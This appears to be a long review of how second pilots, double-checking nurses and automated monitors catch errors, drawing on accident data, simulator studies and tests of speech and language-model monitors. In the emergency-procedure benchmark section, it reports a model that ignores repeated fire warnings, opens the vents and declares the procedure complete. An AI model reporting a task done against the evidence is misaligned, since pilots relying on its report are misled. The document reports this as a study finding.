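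### Accidents and incident reports

The second pilot looks less reliable in reviews of accidents. The best known is *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It covers 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990 in which the agency had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. In 31 of the 37 cases, or 84 per cent, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. There were 70 such failures, 53 of which let through an error that the agency considered a cause of the accident.

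Other reviews have reached similar results. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes report inadequate monitoring in 63 per cent of the approach and landing accidents in one review, and in half of the accidents in another, where crews flew a working aircraft into the ground.

These percentages don't measure how often second pilots miss errors, because they cover only accidents. If a captain descends too low but levels off when the first officer objects, the error causes no accident and doesn't appear in the accident files. Investigators would therefore find a monitoring failure in nearly every accident whether second pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors or only half.

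Accident files are better at showing which errors go unchallenged by the second pilot. Tactical decision errors, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned, made up 22 per cent of the primary errors in the NTSB review but 40 per cent of the unchallenged ones. Errors in following procedures made up 31 per cent of the primary errors but only 16 per cent of the unchallenged ones. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were failures to act. A first officer who sees a captain press the wrong button has a clear moment to object, but there is no obvious moment to speak when a captain fails to go around. The first officer may hope that the captain is about to act. Like Berman, the investigators could not determine whether the silent pilots had failed to notice the error or failed to mention it.

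The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of these accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. One would expect this if first officers are worse than captains at catching the other pilot's errors, but captains may also choose to fly the more difficult legs themselves. The agency drew no conclusion from this difference.

Incident reports record errors that someone caught in time to prevent an accident. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, covers 200 reports that airline crews sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1992 and 1996. The crew noticed the problem in 100 cases, air traffic control noticed it in 84, and an onboard alert flagged it in 23, with some overlap. Controllers noticed a larger share of the errors in Alexander's reports, perhaps because Sumwalt's group left out radio communication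 errors, which controllers are well placed to hear.

These catches often came late. The altitude error averaged 1,100 feet in the reports that gave one, slightly more than the 1,000 feet that normally separated aircraft vertically in much of US airspace. About three-quarters of the lapses began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend. In 40 per cent of the reports, the crew mentioned at most one other flight task at the time, so heavy workload does not fully explain the lapses.

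Sumwalt and colleagues had expected onboard alerts to account for most of the catches and were surprised by the low number. But pilots seldom report an error that a colleague caught within seconds, and they have just as little reason to report one that an alert helped them correct at once. The reports therefore can't be used to compare how many errors alerts and colleagues catch.

In line operations safety audits, an observer rides in the cockpit on normal airline flights, so the results are not limited to flights that went wrong. In the audit results that the Flight Safety Foundation cites, crews whose monitoring was rated poor or marginal had three times as many mismanaged errors as crews whose monitoring was rated good or outstanding. This is good evidence that monitoring matters, although an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle an error may rate its monitoring lower as a result.

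### Two nurses, one dose

Unlike airlines, hospitals have many tasks that only sometimes get a second check. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, and paediatric hospitals have used such double-checks for decades.

A cross-check can be independent or "primed". Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and should receive 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. In an independent check, the second nurse works out 180 milligrams from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, then compares the two. In a primed check, the first nurse shows the second nurse the syringe and says it contains 180 milligrams, and the second nurse agrees. If the first nurse has misread the weight, the independent check has a good chance of revealing it, whereas the primed check mostly tests whether the second nurse can find fault with an answer they have already heard. Staff in some hospital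 pharmacies keep checks independent by doing them at a different time and in a different place from where a colleague prepared the drugs.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses on the ward giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. Nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks that the hospital required, but rarely did so independently. Doses with a primed (non-independent) double-check had no fewer errors than doses that one nurse checked alone, and the errors were no less serious. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

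When nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, errors were less likely and less serious. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a specific doubt, and both people may then look harder. But these nurses may also be more careful in general or have more time, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations. Independent checks were also so rare that the study mainly tested primed ones.

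*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, including only three randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. Only three of the 13 studies were of good quality. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of these three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. A NursingCenter summary (2019) adds that two people were better than one at spotting a wrong vial, but their advantage in catching weight-based dosing errors was not statistically significant. Few of the studies distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones.

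*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a reduction of 29 per cent, or one fewer error for roughly every 1,160 doses. If each check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would take about 120 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for a mild painkiller.

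Simulations show how double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs remained when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 got through to the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. In the other 15, the check did not cover that step. A machine that always ran through every item would fix the incomplete checks, but catching the other 14 errors would take a more independent check, with its own source for the right answer. Incomplete checks are common even without an emergency. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

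Zhao and colleagues attribute skipped checks largely to working conditions, such as interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also skip checks when the risk seems low. When two nurses do check, each may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, much as first officers hesitate to question captains.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, accepts that good studies are lacking but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep independent double-checks and use them selectively. This seems right. The evidence against primed checks is fairly strong, but there is little evidence on independent ones because hospitals so seldom carry them out. A machine could therefore catch more errors than the second nurse usually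 does without being especially sophisticated, provided it worked from the prescription and did not rely on the first nurse's figure for the dose.

### Help that no procedure lists

All the rates so far measure people against a list of required actions. Some of the most useful interventions Dismukes and Berman recorded were not on any such list. As one aircraft was leaving the gate, the first officer overheard a ground controller give another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two nose to nose. The first officer saw the conflict immediately and challenged the controller. On another flight, the captain called for an engine to be shut down as the aircraft approached the gate. This is often routine, but the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, the small generator that would normally take over, was out of service. The first officer pointed this out, and the captain kept both engines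 running.

An engineer could write a rule for either case after hearing about it. The generator rule would be easy to write, but the controller rule would require a machine to follow radio messages meant for other aircraft and work out where everyone was going. In both cases, the first officer needed only a general understanding of what the flight was trying to do and the freedom to speak up about anything that threatened it.

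The trapping rates can leave out this kind of help. Berman counted deviations by the crew, so the ground controller's mistake is not among the 899, and the first officer's catch does not count towards the 18 per cent. A machine could match the second pilot on every row of the table above and still have missed the controller's mistake, letting the two aircraft meet.

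## Simulator experiments that take the second pilot away

Observers on ordinary flights can count what a second pilot catches, but they can't see how the same flight would have gone with one pilot. Researchers can test this in a simulator by giving the same failure to crews of different sizes. NASA and the FAA did this with 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator and published their overall results in 2017.

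Over two days, 18 crews from five US airlines repeatedly flew from Denver to Albuquerque, past thunderstorms and with a live controller on the radio. They faced six different failures. On some flights both pilots worked as usual. On others one pilot flew alone throughout, much as in single-pilot operations. On the rest, one pilot flew while the other rested, much as in extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). The resting pilot sat in the cockpit, cut off from its sights and sounds, and could not rejoin until two minutes after the warning. The cockpit had no new equipment to make up for the missing pilot.

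### Handling a failure alone

One of the failures was a leak that drained a main hydraulic system shortly before descent. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues compared six flights with two pilots, six with a lone pilot and six with a resting captain. Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist, and the others took about three times as long.

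For the crews with a resting captain, most of this delay came from the experiment's rules, which kept the captain away for two minutes. In five of the six crews, the first officer waited for the captain to return before starting the checklist. Without those two minutes, these crews would have been about as fast as the two-pilot crews. More worryingly, the lone pilots were delayed because the leak disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while finding the right page in a handbook. Once they had started the checklist, they did not take significantly longer to finish it.

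Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One, a captain, asked for a holding pattern to gain time and meant to set the autopilot to hold altitude, but selected a mode that allowed the aircraft to descend. When the captain slowed for the hold, the aircraft lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before the captain noticed and blamed the wrong setting. The altitude window was already set to 9,000 feet for the planned descent, so an ordinary altitude alerter would not have sounded.

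The other, a first officer, silenced the horn that signalled the autopilot had disconnected and turned to the checklists without engaging the second autopilot or flying by hand. The aircraft was well balanced and kept to its path. At the planned descent point, the automatic throttle reduced power and the aircraft started down. It descended 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before the first officer reached a checklist note that the second autopilot was available. The controller had already cleared the descent, so the lapse caused no harm. A monitor could catch it with a simple rule, such as repeating an alert whenever neither a pilot nor an autopilot is steering.

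Another failure in the experiment was harder to diagnose. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a broken shaft that stopped one of the aircraft's two working generators. Many warning lights came on at once, and they matched three checklists. Only one included disconnecting the broken drive, which prevents further damage and possibly an engine fire. The overloaded electrical system also kept shutting down the units that pressurise the cabin, so the crew had to watch for this and reset them.

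| Six flights in each column | Two pilots | One pilot resting | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the critical checklist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ran the critical checklist before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lost cabin pressure and put on oxygen masks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time to first electrical checklist | about 100 s | 241 s | about 100 s |

Two-pilot crews ran the critical checklist twice as often as the others, but the numbers are small. If crew size made no difference, chance alone would give the two-pilot crews at least this large an advantage about one time in five. A third of the two-pilot crews never ran the checklist, so the warning system could do more to help crews of any size. Kramer and colleagues point out that the system showed that something had failed but did not identify the root cause.

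One lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to the controller and dealing with the failure that they did no checklists. All three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure flew on without oxygen masks. Some pilots said they couldn't spare the attention to put a mask on, or expected to be low enough not to need one soon. The slowest of the crews without masks took 219 seconds to descend to 10,000 feet. In a real aircraft, popping ears might have alerted them earlier.

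A lone pilot can also misread a warning that works. Faulhaber (2019), in *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, had 14 pilots fly short approaches in an Airbus A320 simulator, alone and with a colleague. On some approaches an engine caught fire. One lone pilot forgot to lower the landing gear, mistook the gear warning for the fire alarm, and realized the mistake too late to avoid a crash landing. With a colleague on board, pilots flying also forgot the landing checklist when distracted, but the pilot monitoring reminded them. With such a reminder, the pilot flying doesn't have to work out what was missed by interpreting one alarm among several.

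Flying alone also changed what pilots were willing to attempt. Four of the 14 carried out the full engine-fire procedure when they had a colleague but skipped or abandoned it when alone. One pilot thought it would be risky without someone watching. Skipping the procedure may be sensible so close to the ground, and six others ignored it with or without a colleague to concentrate on landing. But shutting down an engine is hard to undo, and a pilot who has nobody to confirm the right switch may reasonably decide against it.

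All the NASA and FAA flights with a hydraulic or drive shaft failure landed safely, including the 12 with a lone pilot. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, because if one such flight in ten crashed, 12 safe landings in a row would still happen more than a quarter of the time.

### Workload and safety ratings

After each flight, the pilots in the NASA and FAA experiment rated the flight's safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Pilots flying alone gave the hydraulic failure a median rating of 5 and the drive shaft failure 4.5. Pilots in two-person crews considered both acceptable.

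*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's results for all six failures, which also included unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, runaway rudder trim and the loss of both generators. Every flight landed safely, but lone pilots had a significantly higher workload, and two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and flew more precisely. Pilots generally found the failures unacceptable when their colleague was resting and "completely unacceptable" when they flew alone. They found the generator and rudder failures close to unacceptable even with two pilots. The rudder failure took considerable physical strength to control, which cross-checking could not provide.

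Lone pilots also rated normal flights as unacceptable, although nothing had gone wrong. Their ratings therefore reflect their opinion of flying without a backup as well as what happened in the simulator. That opinion may well be right, but the ratings are not independent evidence for it.

Workload ratings have a different weakness because they can understate how much a second pilot matters. In Faulhaber's experiment, pilots rated a calm approach at 38 out of 100 both alone and with a colleague. With an engine fire, the averages were 57 alone and 50 with a colleague. Flying alone had no statistically significant effect on the overall ratings, although pilots reported significantly more time pressure and frustration. One of the lone pilots also landed with the landing gear up, an error that the overall ratings did not reveal.

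A lower workload can be a sign that checks have disappeared. Gao, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *From Flying to Monitoring in the Future Flight Deck*, asked 57 Boeing 737 pilots to fly or monitor low-visibility approaches. Pilots reported less effort when they monitored the autopilot alone than when they monitored a colleague. Gao and colleagues suggest this was because the pilots no longer had to make callouts, give briefings or cross-check anyone. All the pilots did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference, and a technical fault left the team without flight data to show whether the approaches went equally well.

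### Decisions made before the colleague returns

Checking a setting takes seconds, but deciding where to land with a sick passenger or a damaged aircraft can take many minutes. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested such decisions with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The work contributed to EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

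In each crew, the captain left the simulator to "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar while the other pilot flew alone. When the flying pilot pressed a call button, the captain came back within a few minutes. The captain then had to sit without acting or taking part in decisions until a 15-minute recovery period ended, as if still groggy from sleep.

In one scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires felt dizzy, fainted, recovered and then became critically ill. Four of the nine pilots called the resting captain after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some wanted help before they became busy, while others did not want to wake a captain for a passenger who might recover. Several said they would probably wait longer in real life, where interrupting a colleague's rest could disrupt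 the whole flight. A sleeping second pilot is therefore less useful when the first is reluctant to wake them.

Three of the pilots who waited chose a diversion airport before the captain returned. One headed for Lisbon, having overlooked a notice that the airport was closed because of strong crosswinds. Nothing in the cockpit flagged the mistake. The pilot noticed it only while explaining the situation to the captain, and the crew diverted to Faro. They lost a few minutes, but the consequences could have been much worse if they had discovered the mistake on the approach.

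The captain helped here partly by giving the pilot someone to explain the decision to. A machine might give some of the same help by prompting the pilot to state the reasons for a diversion, and checking an airport against closure notices is simpler. The pilots asked for a system that would suggest airports based on the weather, the runway and any damage to the aircraft. But a second person does not always help. In another crew, the returning captain missed the closure notice and was the first to choose Lisbon.

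Across both scenarios, the pilot flying alone began a diversion in eight of the 18 runs without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period. Crews later changed the airport in four of those eight. These changes did not necessarily correct errors, since two reasonable pilots may weigh weather and distance differently. But they suggest that counting only outright mistakes would greatly understate how often the second pilot affects decisions.

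The other scenario, a flight to San Francisco, was harder. One hydraulic system failed, and a second failed as the captain sat down again. Pilots flying alone rated their mental demand at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 in the sick-passenger scenario. Ratings ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. They may understate the demands of working alone, because six of the nine captains began helping before the recovery period was over. Several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

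All nine pilots switched off the correct hydraulic pumps without a colleague to confirm the switch. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, which set off another warning, and the pilot immediately re-engaged the autopilot. An existing alarm was enough to catch this slip, but choosing Lisbon was a mistake that no cockpit alarm could catch, because none compared the chosen airport with the closure notice.

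Some questionable calculations remained uncorrected after the captain returned. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it was still available. Their results left London, about an hour farther away, as the only airport with a long enough runway, even though the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether these crews forgot the reversers or left them out as a safety margin. If they forgot, both pilots in each crew missed the same thing. The built-in cockpit computer did not receive the aircraft's failure data, so pilots had to enter the failure by hand. A direct connection could make this step safer too.

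### Waking up and working as a crew again

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) describe an experiment in Munich that let the first officer sleep in the cockpit of an Airbus A320 simulator while the captain stayed awake and flew alone. They recruited only five crews in ten months. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the simulated flight began at 6 a.m.

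For two crews, the solo period lasted the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the researchers ended it after 67 minutes by closing the destination airport, and simulated an engine fire three minutes later. The first two crews had the same fire about 40 minutes after their solo period ended, after the first officer had had time to recover.

Sleep measurements were available for two of the three first officers woken early. Those two had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. Crews with a recently woken first officer were still about as fast as the others at the urgent steps. They averaged 1.0 minute to push the fire button, compared with 0.9 for the others, and 2.0 minutes to release the second extinguisher, compared with 1.8. They took longer to clear the fire warning completely, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes,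 but that step is not urgent.

The average times hide one case in which the backup failed. One of the three first officers woken early did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' jobs and tried to cross-check the work alone. The crew completed the fire procedure, so their time looks normal, but for those minutes the aircraft had only one working pilot. An engine fire is also a well-rehearsed emergency with a fixed procedure. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, tends to affect accuracy more than speed, so it might do more harm to a less routine decision, such as choosing between airports.

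Fischer and colleagues measured the sleep of two first officers, and both woke from light sleep. They expect worse sleep inertia after deep sleep or in the middle of the night, when pilots on long flights would most need the rest. But the pilots in the study were already short of sleep, which may have made their inertia worse than it would be after a normal night.

Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone as the first officer slept. Both captains who completed the full two and a half hours were very bored, and several captains suspected that they had briefly fallen asleep. One thought that a tired pilot who had been alone for hours might be a bigger danger in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. Some moved about less than they wanted to, or made fewer calls to the cabin, to avoid waking the first officer. They also thought it nearly impossible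 to go for so long without a toilet break. With no second pilot awake, a sensor would have to detect the drowsiness that a colleague can now notice through conversation.

The test exaggerated some of the fatigue because the captains could not have coffee or food. It also didn't compare them with ordinary two-pilot crews, so it isn't clear how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from the early start. But one captain became less tired once the first officer was back on duty, and attributed this partly to having company again.

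Getting back to work as a crew took effort even when both pilots were alert. In NASA's simulated hydraulic failure, one first officer had the checklist open when the resting captain returned, but did not say which steps had been completed. The captain assumed the earlier steps were done and started with the list of equipment that no longer worked. As a result, neither pilot switched off the overheating pumps, which could have caused a fire, or turned on the backup supply for the rudder. The captain had also missed the original warnings, which the first officer had already cleared. Adding a second pilot led to an error that perhaps neither would have made alone.

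An electronic checklist that records each completed step would remove much of this danger. The A350 study suggests that good displays help, as most of the returning captains said the aircraft's status page made it easy to understand the failures. But the page could not show what the other pilot had already tried, or why that pilot had chosen a particular airport. Crews in the A320 study also found it difficult to work together again after one of them had been out of touch for so long. One captain slowed down to give the first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether this was safe.

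### A second pilot on the ground

A colleague on the ground would already be awake and could serve several aircraft in turn. NASA's Ames Research Center tested this idea in a series of simulations. Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* describes a first experiment in which pilots handled difficult diversions either side by side or in separate rooms with an open microphone. The team found little difference in how well they flew, but separated pilots were confused much more often about what the other was doing, and most preferred to sit together.

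In a shared cockpit, a pilot can see a colleague reach for a knob without either speaking. The team tried to restore some of this visual awareness with a video link, shared charts and touch panels that showed who was responsible for each task and whether the other pilot had acknowledged it. Pilots liked these tools and exchanged more information, especially acknowledgements, when they had them. Every flight ended successfully, but the pilots still preferred sharing a cockpit.

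A later experiment tested whether a ground operator must already know a flight to help it. Some operators had been monitoring the aircraft among several others before it got into trouble, while others took over a flight they had not been following. The team detected no meaningful difference between the two conditions and concluded that an operator with suitable displays could join with little prior knowledge. The result is encouraging for ground support, but it applies only when the pilot asks for help. A pilot who has unknowingly selected the wrong mode will not call, so someone or something else has to notice the error first.

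The ground station also had a program that ranked possible landing sites by risk, taking account of weather and terrain. Nearly all the pilots liked it, but most wanted to know more about why it ranked one runway above another. Without the reasons, a pilot can't easily check the ranking. The Ames team planned to test automated monitoring of the aircraft's systems and flight path in early 2016. The monitoring was meant to let one person on the ground oversee several lone pilots.

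### What a fair test would need

Most of these experiments removed one pilot from a cockpit built for two without adding a new monitor, but the eMCO proposal includes new cockpit technology and help from the ground. Buch (2023), in *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, acknowledged that an A320 cockpit does not represent an aircraft equipped for eMCO, and planned to use failures that would require similar work in both. The more modern A350 also lacked an automated cross-checker. The experiments therefore show what a replacement would have to make up for, and they probably underestimate how well a lone pilot with a good monitor would do.

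Other features of the tests made flying alone look easier than it would be. The hydraulic and drive shaft failures in NASA's tests happened close to the destination, with the route already in the flight computer. Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble. The captains in Munich came back wide awake and often helped before the rules allowed it.

A fairer experiment would compare today's two-pilot crew with a lone pilot who has the proposed monitor and has trained with it. It should also include a lone pilot without the monitor and a two-pilot crew with it. Without these two groups, researchers could conclude that a new warning system replaces the second pilot when it would have helped two pilots just as much. The flights should include long, uneventful periods as well as emergencies, and any pilot who is supposed to be resting should really sleep, at night.

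The choice of errors to plant matters as much as the choice of equipment. Planting only wrong settings would favour the monitor, so some flights should include a misheard clearance, a closed airport or a bad decision that can't be detected from switch positions. Researchers should record how many errors the monitor catches, how many of those the pilot corrects, and how many false alarms the monitor raises. They should also make the monitor fail without warning on some flights to test whether the pilot still checks for errors.

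Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 67 per cent of two-pilot crews and 33 per cent of lone pilots really run the critical checklist, an experiment would need about 35 flights of each kind, rather than six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine backing up a collapsed pilot fails in no more than one incapacitation in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 simulated incapacitations without a failure. The British airline study behind the 1 per cent rule included more than 1,300 during routine checks, so several airlines working together could reach 3,000.

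## Tests of what automated monitors catch and miss

Researchers have also tested automated monitors directly, on recordings, in simulated cockpits and occasionally with airline pilots. The monitors' performance depends a great deal on whether they track a procedure, a radio call, the aircraft's path or the pilot.

### Emergency procedures

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the pilot monitoring during emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. The cockpit is simulated, and a model reads instruments by requesting their values and moves switches by sending commands. Each task starts with a written instruction from the pilot flying to handle the problem. The model then works alone until it declares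 the procedure complete.

An electrical fire in the Cessna shows how the scoring works. The aircraft's handbook requires the crew to cut the electrical power, including the standby battery, close the vents, turn off the cabin heat and air, and discharge the extinguisher. Once the fire is out, they open the vents and restore the power they need. A run succeeds only if every required item is in the right position at the end and the model broke no safety rule during the run. Opening the vents while the fire still burns breaks a rule, so the run fails even if the model closes them afterwards.

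In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost everything else right but left the standby battery armed, because it took that to be the normal setting, and the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and they showed an electrical fire each time. It reasoned that the warning might stay lit until the systems were reset. It then opened the vents, restored power and declared the procedure complete. The evidence of the error was on the display, as it was for the Boeing 737 crew who checked the pressurisation panel twice without noticing that a switch was in the wrong position.

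Each of the 12 models tried every task three times, for a total of 219 runs per model. The table shows the four best results and the worst.

| Model | Runs completed fully and safely | Tasks completed in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
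| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the essential outcome but left other required items undone. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the essential outcome in at least 97 per cent of its runs, so the worst of the danger had probably passed in most of its failures. But a large part of a second operator's job is catching omitted steps, and a checker that leaves something undone in a quarter of emergencies is a weak safeguard against a pilot who also omits steps.

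The omissions were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted 25 steps in its failed runs, but it carried out 88 per cent of them in at least one other attempt at the same task, so most of the omissions were evidently not due to missing knowledge. Running the model twice and comparing the results might therefore expose many of them.

A second run would help less when the model has a reason for its error. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four of the models and found a stated reason for departing from the handbook in 39 per cent of them. Some reasons recurred across models. All four models opened the Cessna's vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on. When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine, to starve the fire, although the handbook requires the flap to be open. Both ideas sound sensible, so a second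 model checking the first would quite likely approve them.

These errors may not disappear quickly as models become more capable. The shared reasons were concentrated in four scenarios, with 20 tasks in total. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 per cent on 20 other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models.

The test was harder than real work in one respect, because the models had no handbook or checklist and had to recall each procedure from memory. A real crew would have the checklist open for most of this work. With the text available, the models would probably omit fewer steps and be less likely to justify closing the cowl flap. More capable models have also appeared since the test, so its scores probably underestimate what a well-equipped assistant could now do.

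In other respects the test was easy. Every task presented the model with a real emergency from the start, so the test didn't measure whether it could notice the first sign of trouble after hours of normal flight, or how often it would raise false alarms. The score also doesn't account for how long the model took. Most importantly, the models carried out procedures themselves, and checking a pilot who is carrying them out is a related but different skill.

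The most promising cross-checker in the experiment may be the program that scored the models. Yuan and colleagues built it by turning the two handbooks into required switch positions and 259 safety rules, such as keeping the vents closed until the fire is out. It found every omission and every violation that its rules covered. A similar program in a cockpit could warn a pilot who reached for the vents too early, without using a language model. This would be harder than scoring the experiment, because the program would have to infer from the aircraft's sensors which emergency was under way and whether the fire was out, while the scoring program already had this information.

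### Wrong readbacks on the radio

Air traffic controllers already listen for errors when pilots read back instructions. An automated monitor that also checks these readbacks could catch a mishearing before anyone acts on it.

*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a system that transcribes the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback, then compares the callsign, command and number in each. In one recording, a controller told a flight to contact another controller on frequency 121.9. The pilot repeated the frequency but left the airline's name out of the callsign, and the system correctly reported no error. In another, it detected an error in a pilot's readback of a descent to flight level 130, or roughly 13,000 feet.

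Dangerous differences between an instruction and its readback can be hard to tell from harmless ones. *SCOPE* (2026) gives two examples that a small classifier got wrong and a language model got right. In the first, a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30" and added a digit to the flight number. The classifier accepted this readback. In the second, it rejected a readback that shortened a long approach clearance but kept everything essential. A simple count of matching words would rate the harmless readback as worse, because it left out several words while the dangerous one was only a digit or two away from the instruction.

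*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) classifies readbacks by error type and risk. A hesitant "ehm" before a correct altitude makes no difference to safety, but if the pilot omits the assigned heading, the controller cannot verify that the aircraft will fly the right track.

Speech recognition errors also cause false alarms. If a clearance and its readback each contain ten words that matter, and the recogniser gets 99 per cent of words right, it will get at least one of the 20 words wrong in about 18 per cent of exchanges. If pilots read back fewer than one clearance in 100 incorrectly, most of the resulting alerts will be false, as in the earlier example of rare wrong entries. The system could reduce these false alerts by using context, such as which flights are on the frequency and which altitudes are plausible for them. But relying on context may also make it miss errors that sound plausible,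 such as the usual altitude in place of the assigned one.

Even perfect readback detection would catch only errors in the readback itself. It would miss the error if a pilot read back 270 correctly and then dialed 280, or if a controller gave the wrong instruction and the pilot repeated it accurately. In the incident with the 11,000-foot clearance, the system would have helped only if the crew had read back the wrong altitude.

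To catch a controller's error, a monitor needs a wider view of the traffic, like that of the first officer who overheard the ground controller's mistake. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation for testing assistants that try to catch such errors. Its example assistant combines radio calls, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast, and a language model decides whether to issue a warning. In preliminary trials where two aircraft were about to use the same runway, the first warning took about 7.7 seconds on average. Speech recognition took about 5.9 seconds and image analysis took 0.4 seconds.

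An aircraft landing at 140 knots travels about 550 metres in 7.7 seconds. That delay may be acceptable when a controller clears someone onto a runway well before another aircraft lands, but not when the landing aircraft is nearly there. Faster speech recognition would remove most of the delay. Garib and colleagues also point out that the usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words it gets wrong, does not show how those errors affect pilots and controllers in a critical moment.

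### Unstable approaches

On Berman's flights, crews usually continued unstabilised approaches when they should have gone around. SafeTEAM, an EU-funded project, developed an assistant for this problem, and *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) tested it with airline pilots. Four nautical miles from the runway, a learned model uses measurements such as speed, height, wind and flap setting to predict whether the approach will be unstable. If it predicts an unstable approach, the assistant shows a yellow "STABILIZE" message on the pilot's main display.

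On recorded airline flights, the model had a sensitivity of 53 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and 85 per cent of its alerts were correct. It missed nearly half of the unstable approaches but rarely gave false alerts, which is a reasonable balance for a cockpit.

The assistant did much worse in the simulator. Five pilots from three airlines took part, and eight of the 24 recorded approaches were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was too fast. The assistant raised two alerts, one of them false, giving a sensitivity of 12.5 per cent and a positive predictive value of 50 per cent. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the sensitivity had still been 53 per cent, the assistant would have caught one or none of the eight unstable approaches only about one time in 40.

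The change of setting probably mattered more. The model had been trained on Airbus A320 flights, but the simulator represented a Dornier 728, a smaller jet. Before the pilots arrived, Beller and colleagues had the simulator refly 88 unstable approaches from an airline that had supplied no training data. The model flagged only 21 (24 per cent). The team could not tell whether the new airline, the airports or the simulated aircraft had caused the drop.

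They adjusted the speed signal and made the assistant more sensitive by having it raise an alert whenever the model put the chance of a stable approach below 95 per cent. Even so, the model rated every one of the 24 approaches at least 94 per cent likely to be stable. If an airline bought such a monitor because it scored well on recorded flights, the monitor could perform much worse than expected after a change of fleet, and the airline might not notice for some time.

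A simpler machine could do part of this job. The test's rules required the aircraft, at 1,000 feet, to be no more than 10 knots above its reference speed or 5 below it, descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, close to the glidepath and with the landing gear and flaps set. A program can compare each number with its limit and announce "twenty knots fast". None of the monitoring pilots on Berman's flights did as much. The program needs no training data, and it would work on either an Airbus or a Dornier as long as someone had entered the right limits.

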